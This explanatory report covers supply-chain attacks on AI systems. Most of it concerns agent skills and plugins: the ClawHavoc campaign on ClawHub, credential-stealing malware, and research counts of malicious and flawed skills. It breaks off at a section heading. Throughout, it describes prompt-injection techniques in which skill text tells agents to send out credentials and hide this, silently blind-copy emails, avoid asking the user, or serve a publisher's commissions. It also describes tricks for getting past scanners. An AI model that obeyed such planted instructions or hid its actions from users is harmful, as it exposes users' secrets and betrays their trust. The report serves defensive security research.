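# Supply chain risks in AI skills, plugins and machine learning pipelines

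## How AI systems are built from third-party parts

The organisation that runs an AI system usually wrote only some of its parts. The training data comes from web pages and datasets that other people published. Much of the software that trains and serves the model consists of open-source libraries, and the model itself may come from another laboratory. Once the system is in use, its owners add connectors, plugins and skills written by strangers. A *supply chain attack* reaches its victims through a part they obtain from someone else. The attacker alters an existing part or publishes a malicious one, and everyone who installs it is exposed to the attack.

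A *model input* is what a finished model receives in use, such as a prompt, an image or a retrieved page. Attackers can also work through inputs, but the damage tends not to last as long. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists the effect of a malicious prompt as lasting for a session, and that of a compromised dependency or plugin as persistent and spreading through the update channel.

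*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With their indirect dependencies, the total comes to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

### From training data to release

Suppose a company wants a coding agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as a command shell to act on an engineer's behalf. The company downloads a model with public weights, trains it further on code and documentation, builds the surrounding software from open-source libraries, and releases the agent to its engineers. Each stage has an injection point, a place where an outsider's data, code or instructions can enter.

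The first stage of building an AI system is preparing the training data. Crawlers gather text and code, annotators label some of it, and cleaning software removes duplicates and errors. Anyone who can publish a page that a crawler will visit, or who has write access to the company's storage, can change this data. A compromised package in the cleaning software could also alter it silently, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025). Training data changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so poisoned data can alter that behaviour without running any code. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that developers' standard quality checks can miss a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Cesarano and Monperrus give an example of how much material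 enters datasets unread. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. By then the dataset had already been used to build the image generator Stable Diffusion, and nobody could fully list the many generators derived from it.

Libraries are the part of the supply chain that AI shares with all other software. A program's dependency list names the packages it needs, and an installation tool downloads them from a public site called a registry. The packages' code then runs with all of the program's permissions. On a training server, these may include access to the dataset and to cloud credentials.

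Attackers exploit package names. In *typosquatting*, the attacker registers a name that closely resembles a popular one so that people install the wrong package by mistake. In *dependency confusion*, the attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses only internally, so that the company's installation tool fetches the public impostor. A newer variant relies on language models, which sometimes write code that refers to packages that do not exist. As Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, an attacker can then register the invented name. *Pinning* fixes a dependency to one exact version, so that later changes are not installed automatically. It helps against a bad future release, but not if the pinned version was already bad.

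The downloaded model is a file of weights, possibly with an adapter, a small add-on that someone trained separately. Pickle, a Python format long used for such files, can run code as soon as a program loads one. Safer formats hold only numbers, but the numbers still determine what the agent does, and inspecting them does not reveal what that will be. With ordinary software, a suspicious customer can sometimes rebuild the program from source and check that the result matches the published file bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for models because the order in which graphics processors finish their work and the rounding of numbers vary between runs, so two honest training runs produce different weights. A matching hash, the fingerprint of a file's contents, therefore shows that the company received the file the publisher posted, but not how the publisher made it.

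The last stage before deployment is the build system, which automatically tests, packages and publishes the code. It holds credentials for package registries, model registries and production servers, so anyone who can edit its workflow files can use those credentials. *Signing* a release attaches a cryptographic mark that lets anyone check who issued the file and whether it has changed since. Sigstore, a widely supported signing system, ties each signature to a short-lived certificate and records it in a public log (Red Hat, 2026). But an attacker inside the build system gets a valid signature for malicious code, because the legitimate system produced the file. Cesarano and Monperrus report that this happened to LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in early 2026.

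### Connectors, plugins and skills

The company's engineers now begin to extend their working agent. They can add an *MCP server*, a connector that gives an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol. They can add a *skill*, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Or they can install a *plugin*, a bundle that may contain skills, connectors and scripts that run automatically.

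Li, Wu and colleagues trace how these extensions became easier to write and harder to check. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, had to describe every operation in a typed form. Their code ran on the provider's own servers, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before listing it. MCP, which dates from November 2024, kept the typed operations, but its servers may run on the user's machine and nobody has to review them. Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, replaced the typed form with ordinary prose, and anybody who can write a page of instructions can publish one.

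Plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run with the engineer's own privileges. Anthropic's documentation states that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." An enabled plugin is active in every session, even when the engineer doesn't use it. Its hooks are commands that run automatically on events such as the start of a session or an edit to a file, and its MCP servers also start automatically. Installing a plugin also installs any other plugins it declares as dependencies. The engineer can usually read a list of components before installing, but for a local or custom marketplace the screen may show only a notice that they will be discovered during installation.

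How much checking has happened by then depends on the source. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that the Claude Code marketplace had no centralised vetting. That is no longer true of Anthropic's own directory, which scans each new version and holds some for human review. Under some settings, later versions that pass the scan go live without human review. The criticism still applies outside that directory, since any repository with a catalogue file can serve as a marketplace. Even a careful review of a plugin does not cover what a remote connector will return later, because its operator can change the server's responses without touching the plugin's code.

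The table lists the injection points in the order in which the company meets them, with model input at the end for comparison.

| Injection point | Who can write to it | What the machine or model does with it | Whose privileges | Who checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose page a crawler visits; dataset publishers; annotators; people with access to storage | Training turns it into weights | Those of the finished model and its tools | The developer's quality filters, before training |
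| Software libraries | Maintainers; anyone who takes over their accounts; anyone who registers a confusable name | The machine runs the code on installation or use | Those of the program that uses the library | The company's vulnerability scanner, if it has one, at the build |
| Model files | Whoever trains, converts or uploads them | The machine loads them; some formats run code; the weights steer the agent | Those of the program that loads the file | Registry scans after upload; the company's tests before release |
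| Build and release system | Anyone who can edit a workflow or steal a publishing credential | It packages, signs and publishes the product | Those of the publisher | Code reviewers, where the project requires review of workflow files |
| Connectors (MCP servers) | The server's author and its operator | The model reads tool descriptions and results; a local server also runs as a program | Local: the user's. Remote: whatever access the user grants | The user, on connecting; some clients ask again before an action |
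| Plugins | The author; anyone who can write to the repository | The machine runs hooks and scripts and starts servers; the model reads the skills | The user's | Anthropic's directory, before publication; elsewhere often only the user |
| Skills | The author; anyone who takes over the account | The model follows the text; the machine runs the scripts | The user's, unless a sandbox limits them | Registry scanners; the user, once, on installation |
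| Updates to plugins and skills | Whoever controls the source on that day | New text and code replace the old | The user's, under the original approval | Anthropic's directory, for each version; elsewhere often nobody |
| Model input | Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it | The model takes it in and may follow it as an instruction | Those of the agent | Input filters and approval prompts, during use |

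### What a skill contains

A skill is simple enough to show whole. One that drafts release notes for the company's engineers might look like this:

```
release-notes/
├── SKILL.md             name, description and instructions
├── scripts/
│   └── changes.py       code that the agent runs
├── references/
│   └── style.md         further text, for use when needed
├── install.sh           setup script
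└── requirements.txt     Python packages that changes.py needs
```

The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, it opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, and after that the author may write anything. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, in March 2026 and found that 44.3% contained executable code, while the rest contained only prose.

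The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. When an engineer asks for release notes, the model compares the request with the descriptions and picks the skill that seems to fit. The agent then loads the skill's full SKILL.md file into the model's context, the text the model is working from, and loads further files if the instructions call for them. Because the model relies on a description written by the skill's author, the author can word it to try to get the skill chosen more often.

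SKILL.md might then give the command as `python3 scripts/changes.py "<branch>"`, with a placeholder that the agent fills from the engineer's request or from something it has read. The host program runs the finished command on the engineer's machine, with the engineer's privileges, and adds the script's output, but normally not its source code, to the model's context. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a demonstration by Cato Networks researchers in which a supposed GIF converter installed ransomware while it returned harmless output to the agent. If a script prints a password, the password stays in the conversation, where a later attack can get at it.

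Claude Code and similar hosts do not run the installer automatically, but SKILL.md can instruct the agent to run install.sh, or to download a script from the web and pass it straight to the shell. An author can list the tools a skill needs in an optional field, `allowed-tools`, which the specification marks as experimental. Claude Code uses the field when authorising tools, but Anthropic's software kit for building agents ignores it, so the same skill can have narrow or broad permissions depending on where it runs.

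A skill's dependencies are hard to find because the open format has no standard place to declare them. OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves, has added its own fields for installers and environment variables, but elsewhere the evidence is scattered across the header, the prose and the scripts. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool to recover dependencies and ran it on 1.43 million skills. They found that 8.92% depended on other skills, 15.48% on software packages and 22.25% on outside services. Over 70% of the packages from the two main registries, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, came in through another skill, so someone reading only the first skill would not see them. Names often don't identify a single skill, since 58.73% of the skills shared a name with at least one other.

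### Why text can carry an attack

An ordinary software package also comes with text, such as a manual or a list of changes. A malicious sentence there can fool a human reader, but the computer doesn't execute it. To attack the machine directly, the package's author has to write code, and security tools can scan for suspicious code.

An agent follows the prose instructions in a skill's SKILL.md file much as it follows those of the company that deployed it, and it can act on them through a shell. Red Hat illustrates this with two versions of a short skill that checks a project's configuration file. The harmless version tells the agent to read the file and report missing entries. The other adds a paragraph, in the same helpful tone, that tells the agent to read the user's cloud credentials "for accurate environment detection", send them to a web address and not bother the user with the details.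 A program that scans for dangerous function calls would miss this because the skill file contains no function calls.

Database designers fixed a similar weakness with parameterised SQL queries, which send the command separately from the values a user typed, so a value can never become part of the command. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation. A skill author's instructions and any text the skill later retrieves arrive as the same kind of material. To reject an improper instruction, a filter would need information about the skill's purpose, and the only statement of that purpose is a description the skill's author wrote. Descriptions also load at startup for every installed skill, so a malicious description can affect the agent even if nobody uses the skill.

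ClawHub runs scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent alongside its own, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). Red Hat's conclusion that skill text has no automated defence is therefore too strong if it means that nobody tries to provide one. Still, a user would struggle to act on the scanners' results. NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills in that study, and *After the Party* (2026) found that the registry's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered.

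### Malicious components, honest flaws and hostile inputs

Discussions of agent security often conflate three problems that have different causes and remedies. A malicious component is one whose author, or someone who took over the author's account, intends harm, and the remedy is to remove it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) recounts an audit of ClawHub in which Koi Research found 341 malicious skills. An honest component with a flaw contains a mistake by its author and needs to be repaired. A hostile model input is content that an attacker prepares for the model to read, and the components around the model may be entirely sound.

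Hostile input against agents usually takes the form of *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's README file contains an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program, and a carelessly built assistant does so. This example is close to the border between hostile input and a malicious component, because the same README would have been part of a malicious component if the company had adopted the project as a dependency.

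Hostile input is more dangerous when a skill has an unintentional flaw. Li, Guo and colleagues found a business-travel skill that pastes city names and dates into a shell command without checking them. A shell treats text inside certain symbols as a further command to run, so an attacker can send the company a travel-approval email with such a command in the destination "city" field, without tampering with the skill or the registry. If the agent copies the field into the vulnerable script, the shell runs the command with the employee's privileges, within reach of the login tokens and passenger identity numbers that the skill keeps on disk. In the researchers' trials with a live agent, however, the agent's own shell ran the planted command before any of the skill's code started, so this attack did not need the flaw.

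A second skill in the same study takes less work to exploit. As its author intended, it sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asks for a short Python function to find the chapters, and runs whatever code the model returns. An instruction hidden in the book can make the model add the attacker's code. That code can access the secrets of other installed skills and the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

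People do not always agree on whether such a component is flawed. Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from whatever project the user had open and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. Researchers at Pluto Security planted rule files disguised as ordinary project conventions. According to Red Hat, all five of their test payloads made Claude Opus 4.6 leak environment variables and local secrets. Pluto reported a vulnerability, but Anthropic closed the report as intended behaviour because, in its view, a user who agrees to trust a directory has agreed to trust the instructions inside it.

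## Malicious skills on ClawHub

In the last days of January 2026, attackers began filling ClawHub with skills that led people to install password-stealing malware. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and chat apps. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there. Snyk (2026), which sells software security tools, notes that the registry required no code signing or security review. Submissions rose from fewer than 50 skills a day in mid-January to more than 500 a day by early February.

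### Who published the skills, and who found them

*ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January, when an account named aslaep123 published a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Three more malicious skills appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published another 386, of which 354 came from the account hightower6eu. By 5 February, Antiy had traced malicious packages to 12 accounts. Two of these, hightower6eu and sakaen736jih, had uploaded nine-tenths of the total.

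Antiy thinks confusion around OpenClaw helped the attackers. The project had changed its name twice in a short time, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw, and users had trouble telling official material from imitations.

The security company Koi (2026) made the campaign public on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had set up an OpenClaw agent to help with his work, and the agent regularly installed new skills from ClawHub. Yomtov did not know who, if anyone, had vetted those skills, so he used the agent to audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and validated every finding himself. The audit identified 341 malicious skills. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc. Snyk credits another group, OpenSourceMalware, with first documenting a coordinated campaign, which then included just over 30 skills.

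Koi classified the other six skills separately from the ClawHavoc skills, but the distinction is weak. Three of the six came from aslaep123, the account that made the first upload. They asked users to install a fake login tool instead of the fake helper program used by the ClawHavoc skills, but on a Mac both sets of skills fetched their malware from the same server. Antiy does not establish how the people behind the 12 accounts are related.

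Most of the disguises would appeal to users with assets worth stealing. Koi counted 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, and 34 that posed as Polymarket bots. Another 57 offered to summarise or download YouTube videos, which widened the audience. Koi also found 29 skills that typosquatted ClawHub's command-line tool and 28 that claimed to keep the user's software up to date.

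### From a prerequisite to an infection

A typical ClawHavoc skill contained no malware but instructed the user to install it. Its SKILL.md described a plausible tool, often at length. Antiy found documents of 500 to 700 lines and suspects that the attackers generated them with AI. A "Prerequisites" section said that the skill would not work until the user installed the malware, which was presented as a helper program with a name such as openclaw-agent or openclaw-core.

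On Windows, the link led to a password-protected archive on GitHub, with the password shown next to it. Antivirus software couldn't scan the archive without the password, but the victim could still open it. The program inside recorded keystrokes and collected credentials.

The instructions told Mac users to copy a command from a public text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal. The command displayed a reassuring installer address, while an encoded part of it, unreadable at a glance, contacted the attackers' server and ran the script that came back. That script downloaded a program, removed the attributes macOS uses to mark files from the internet, and started the program. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that using the text-sharing site also let the attackers change the payload without editing the published skill.

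The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, or AMOS, which its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It showed a fake dialogue box to get the user's system password. It then collected passwords from the Mac's keychain and browsers, along with Telegram chats, SSH keys, command histories, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and sent everything to the attackers in a compressed file. The program decrypted most of its text only while running, which makes it hard to recognise. Antiy lists one sample that 26 of 65 antivirus engines detected on VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files.

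Published accounts differ on who ran the commands. Antiy describes ClawHavoc as tricking people into running them, using a new version of "ClickFix", in which an attacker persuades someone to paste in a command to fix an invented problem. Many OpenClaw users were engineers and programmers, and Antiy argues that such people are wary of odd email attachments but less careful with developer tools, where installing another component is routine. Unit 42 and the news site The Decoder instead say the agent fetched and ran the payload.

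An agent with shell access may carry out a setup step itself, while an agent without it may pass the same step on to its user as a reasonable request. Confining the agent is therefore an incomplete defence, because it does not stop the user from pasting the command into their own Terminal.

Three of the skills that Koi set apart contained their own malicious code. Two were Polymarket tools that seemed to work as advertised. Whenever the user searched for a market, however, a single line about 180 lines into the code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Koi thinks the attacker put the line there because reviewers concentrate on installation steps. The third, a weather skill named rankaj, read the settings file where OpenClaw users keep their keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to a web address.

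Deleting the skill did not always end the infection. According to Unit 42, some of the fake updaters also created a scheduled task that kept the attackers connected after the skill was gone. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent does in later sessions. For the same reason, Snyk advises users to check the agent's memory files, which persist between sessions, for changes they did not make.

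### Reconciling 341, 824 and 1,184

The three best-known totals for malicious skills on ClawHub are not a series, so putting them in order of size does not show how the campaign grew over time. The largest, Antiy's 1,184, dates from 5 February, eleven days before Koi raised its own total to 824.

Koi's original count of 341 malicious skills covers the 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit, so it excludes skills already removed. Antiy's count of 1,184 draws on the registry's upload history and includes skills that ClawHub had since taken down. By the time Antiy published, the clean-up had left 3,498 skills on the site. Most of the 1,184 were no longer among them, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of ClawHub was malicious. Antiy also counts packages, and it does not explain whether two versions of one skill make two packages. If they do, the number of separate skills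 was lower.

The figure of 824 is Koi's running total of malicious skills as of 16 February. Koi had kept scanning as ClawHub grew to more than 10,700 skills, and had found malicious ones in about 25 new categories, including fake security scanners. Koi does not state how many of the 824 were still available that day, so 7.7% is only a rough estimate of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious.

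Snyk arrived at a far smaller number the same week. Its ToxicSkills audit scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh, and its researchers then read hundreds of them and confirmed 76 as malicious. They did not read every skill, so 76 is not an estimate of the total. The audit counts a skill once however many versions it has, but counts it again if someone republishes it under another name or account.

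Snyk's article reports that 1,467 skills, or 36.8%, had a security flaw of some kind, which could be as minor as an honest author's carelessly stored password. The scanner found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Both claims in the article's title, "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills, are therefore wrong by its own data. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, present the same audit more soberly, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads and a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills.

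| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the researchers examined | Removed uploads included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | No |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 packages | ClawHub's upload history | Yes |
| Snyk | 5 February | 76 | 3,984 skills, with human review of hundreds | Yes, if removed after collection; 8 were still online |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | ClawHub as it grew past 10,700 skills | Apparently, as a running total |

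According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender reported a still higher share in early February, finding malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it had analysed. All these companies sell protection against such skills, which gives them some reason to prefer the larger of two defensible numbers. But they agree that hundreds of malicious skills reached the registry within days and that a few accounts published most of them.

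### A study that ran the skills it suspected

Harmless code can look malicious. A skill that reads an API key from the computer's settings may be stealing the key, or may need it to do its job. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell malicious skills from harmless ones by running the suspicious skills and watching what happened.

In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community sites that index skills in public GitHub repositories. They did not use ClawHub. A first filter searched each skill for 14 patterns, such as code that downloads and runs a script. Because manipulative prose has no fixed form, they also had GPT-5.2 read each SKILL.md for attempts to override the user's instructions or steer the agent towards unsafe actions. The filter picked out 4,287 skills.

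The researchers then ran each of these skills in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds at a time. They planted fake API and SSH keys as bait and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. They tried several invocations of each skill, some of them written by a language model from the skill's description. The monitors detected suspicious behavior in 762 skills. Two of the researchers independently compared what each of these did with what its documentation described, and 157 were confirmed as malicious because both researchers judged them at least probably so. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools for jobs such as penetration testing or password management.

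The registries' maintainers reviewed the 157 for themselves and removed 147 within 30 days, which is decent outside support for the verdicts.

#### Thieves and hijackers

Only eight skills both ran a script from the attacker's server and overrode the agent's instructions. Liu and colleagues define two types of attacker by which of these techniques they use. Data Thieves, with 110 skills, run outside code and mostly want credentials. Agent Hijackers, with 16, rewrite the agent's instructions to control what it does.

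One actor produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills in the study from a template. Each copy impersonated a different brand, in sectors from finance to healthcare, and assured users that it never transmitted their credentials. Each also installed a script from the actor's server. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, so a simple comparison between skills at upload could have stopped more than half of the malicious skills.

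Malicious skills that hijack an agent are harder to catch when their instructions keep it from consulting the user. One email skill contained instructions to blind-copy messages to an outside address without asking the user for permission or mentioning it. A Slack skill contained instructions not to use the tool that lets the agent ask the user questions.

A few attackers targeted the program around the model. One skill redirected every request meant for Claude through the attacker's server, which could then read the user's prompts and documents. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that made the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files. A reviewer would have been unlikely to notice the added lines in a document of almost 500 lines.

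Names and file sizes were not useful warning signs. One skill described as a calculator opened a reverse shell. Mismatches between documentation and behaviour were a better sign. Of the 157 skills, 115 did something that a reader could not have inferred from their documentation, most often contacting an undisclosed network address. Only 15 skills disguised their code.

#### What sat in SKILL.md

The 157 skills contained a total of 632 malicious features. Liu and colleagues call these "vulnerabilities", although the skills' developers added them deliberately. SKILL.md files contained 84.2% of them, script files contained 8.5%, and the rest were in configuration files and elsewhere.

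Only 209 of the study's 632 features belong to its instruction-level categories, such as overriding the user's wishes or leaking the conversation, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that attackers now work mainly by persuading the model. SKILL.md held 532 of the features (84.2%), and at least 323 of those must have been of other kinds, such as ordinary commands for the agent to download and run a script. A scanner that opens only script files would miss these commands, but one that also reads commands in text files has a fair chance of catching them. The actor with the template made more than half of the skills, which strongly affects the 84.2% figure.

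### Why 0.16% and 12% can both be right

Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of their skills as malicious. Koi's 341 out of 2,857 comes to 11.9%, about 75 times as much.

Nearly all of the gap comes from one campaign. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. A handful of accounts had uploaded near-copies to a small registry, and Koi published its count the day after the biggest upload. Liu and colleagues studied other registries, with more than thirty times as many skills, and a single actor still supplied most of the malicious skills they found. Malicious skills come in batches, so the percentage in any one registry depends heavily on whether someone has just uploaded a batch.

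The two teams also set different standards of proof. A skill was counted among the 157 only if it misbehaved within about a minute in a Linux container. The ClawHavoc instructions were for Windows and macOS and often asked a person to act, so this test might well have missed many of them.

Liu and colleagues describe 157 as a lower bound, and their own check suggests the true number could be much higher. They reread a tenth of the 4,130 suspect skills they had not confirmed as malicious. About 2% of that sample were attacks the test had missed, which would mean roughly 80 more among all the suspects. Another 93% contained "dormant triggers", code that did not activate in the time allowed, and the researchers do not establish how much of it was hostile. If all of it were, the rate would rise to about 4%, not counting anything the first filter missed. That is 25 times the published rate but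 a third of Koi's.

Neither percentage is a user's chance of installing malware. Both give a skill that nobody has downloaded the same weight as a popular one.

### The response, and what got past it

ClawHub at first relied on its maintainers and users for moderation. By 3 February, the maintainers had removed malicious skills by hand. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and the registry automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. Koi released Clawdex, itself a skill installed from ClawHub, which checks other skills against a list of known malicious ones.

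Some malicious skills stayed online despite these measures. On 5 February Snyk could still find eight of the 76 it had confirmed. Antiy found 60 packages from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Antiy called the reporting feature necessary but far from sufficient, and urged ClawHub to adopt the automated analysis and dedicated response team that phone app stores have developed over years of similar attacks.

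VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported on 2 February that hundreds of the more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious. VirusTotal used an AI-based check that reads both SKILL.md and the scripts. OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, and ClawHub began to screen skills with VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan, and to block downloads of those they flagged as malicious.

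Unit 42 studied the registry under this regime from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two were barely disguised copies of the ClawHavoc skills. An account published them on 17 May as assistants for TradingView, a market-charting site, with the same kind of prerequisite section and the same detour through a text-sharing site. Only the server and the data-stealing program were new. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other. More than 300 skills had used this lure in February, so ClawHub's scanners should have been able to detect it by May.

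The third skill, omnicogg, evaded the scanners through its size. Its author put the malicious command at the start of a README file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The security company JFrog had publicly disclosed omnicogg in March, yet anyone could still download it in mid-May. It used the original campaign's server, which was still delivering malware more than three months after Koi had published the address.

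The remaining two skills did not steal passwords. One, money-radar, offered to compare brokers, banks and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent first had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and SKILL.md required it to always give the links that earned the publisher a commission. Users received paid promotion presented as the agent's own advice, and the publisher could change the products at any time without changing the skill.

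The other, letssendit, enlisted agents in a scheme to launch a joke cryptocurrency. The agents paid into the operator's digital wallet, and the operator bought the new coin at its lowest price before passing any on to them. The operator could sell once outside buyers had mistaken the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this fraud and describes the technique as new. A conventional malware scanner would find little in either skill, because the harm comes from the agent serving someone other than its user.

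OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that Unit 42 had named. ClawHub announced its partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so the scanners' failure rate can't be calculated from the five it found.

### Later counts

The skill ecosystem has since grown well beyond ClawHub, and researchers now study larger samples. The antivirus company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills for its threat report on the first half of 2026. It flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). About one in 300 was therefore malicious, which is twice the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed but far below the rate on ClawHub in February. This suggests that the ClawHub figure reflected an outbreak and that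 the usual rate is well below 1%.

ESET also shows why the suspicious skills far outnumber the malicious ones. A third of the skills it analysed communicate over the internet without checks or limits, and 23% execute commands for the user. Both are risky, but many useful skills need these abilities. Fewer than 1% send the data they gather to an outside destination.

In October 2026, VirusTotal published an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, more than ten times as many as in its first report. Submissions are not a census of any registry, so this total, unlike Koi's 2,857, can't be used as the denominator for a percentage. A companion piece, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), describes a weakness in human review. An author can put instructions in a comment that disappears when a website displays the document, or write them in invisible characters,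 so that the reviewer sees a harmless page even though the agent reads the whole file. Liu and colleagues had recorded 16 instances of hidden instructions among their 632 malicious features.

The largest download figure, 1.7 million, comes from August. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs found attackers had cloned existing skills and later added credential-stealing code to the copies, one family of which had reached that total. Downloads do not measure infections, and Snyk cautions against assuming that every malicious skill succeeds. The ClawHub counts are of skills, so the number of people who lost passwords or money is unknown.

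## Vulnerable skills written by honest authors

A skill can put its user at risk without anyone intending it. An author might list an outdated library or write a script that pastes text into a command. The mistake does no harm until an attacker finds a way to reach it, and agents provide one by copying text from emails and web pages into the commands they run. In a study published in November 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues looked for these mistakes in all 48,682 skills they had collected from ClawHub, then tested whether an attacker could exploit the mistakes they found.

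The study assumes a fairly weak attacker. The victim has installed an honest author's skill and runs it through an agent with a command shell. The attacker can read the skill's published code and plant text in something the agent will process (indirect prompt injection), but cannot change the skill, the registry, the model or the user's request. The attacker wants to run code or read credentials with the user's authority.

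The researchers excluded deliberately malicious skills, which they defined as those showing at least two of eight signs, such as disguised code or instructions to hide something from the user. An automatic check found a single sign in 13 of the 315 skills with a confirmed code flaw, and manual review cleared all 13, so misjudged intent could barely change the count.

### Screening and manual review

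The researchers first ran automatic detectors over the registry. One compared the package versions that skills use with a public database of known vulnerabilities (entries in the main public catalogue are called CVEs). Another traced the agent's input through the skill authors' own Python and JavaScript code, and raised an alert if the input could reach a function that runs text as a command or as code without passing an effective check. Two more searched for risky installation commands and for code that prints credentials.

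One researcher then read all 3,428 cases that the four main detectors had flagged. The share that survived this reading varied enormously.

| What the detector looked for | Skills flagged | Confirmed by review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dependency with a known CVE | 1,555 | 47 in which agent input reaches the vulnerable function | 3.0% |
| A path from agent input to a function that runs it | 848 | 315 | 37.1% |
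| A command in SKILL.md that downloads a script and runs it | 727 | 445 | 61.2% |
| Code that prints a credential | 433 | 22 | 5.1% |

A second researcher relabelled all 848 code cases and a sample of each other kind. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was above 0.9 for dependencies, installation commands and printed credentials, but only about 0.65 for code flaws. The disagreements were mostly about whether an attacker could influence a particular setting through the agent or only the person who installed the skill could set it. The figure of 315 uses the first researcher's labels, so another reviewer might have reached a somewhat different total. It also leaves out flaws in shell scripts, and 14% of the skills contain such scripts.

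The researchers estimate that 910 skills have a risky installation command in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that have one in an installer file. A scanner that reads only installer files would miss nearly all of them.

### Old libraries, mostly out of reach

The dependency scan could identify exact package versions for 3,128 skills. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%) used a version with a known CVE. That is only 3.2% of ClawHub, because most skills declare no packages in a file the scanner can read.

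In npm, 93% of CVEs entered projects before anyone had disclosed them, so the software appeared sound when developers chose it. On ClawHub, by contrast, 78.3% of the affected skills had at least one CVE that was already public when the author published the skill. These CVEs had typically been public for 676 days, and a fixed version of the package nearly always existed. The 78.3% includes cases where an author named a package without a version and the scanner chose one. The share falls to 57.1% if we count only versions that authors had pinned.

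Lists from five authors account for 85.8% of the exact Python package versions with known flaws. These lists are the kind produced by `pip freeze`, a command that lists every Python package installed on a computer, whether or not the project needs it. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. Six months later, 55% of the affected skills had a new version, but authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases.

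Attackers can seldom exploit these CVEs. Only about a quarter were in packages that the skill loads when it runs; the rest were in development tools, test files or packages the skill never uses. Even when a skill loads a vulnerable package, it usually doesn't call the faulty function. For instance, three image-processing skills triggered an alert for a function that none of them calls.

Agent input reached the vulnerable function in 47 skills, but most of those flaws are of little use to an attacker. Three CVEs account for 28 of the 47 skills. Two let an attacker crash or hang a program, and the third leaks a password only if the user keeps a particular credentials file. In the whole registry, Li and colleagues found five skills with a reachable dependency flaw of a type that would help an attacker working through an agent, such as code execution.

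### How text in an email becomes a command

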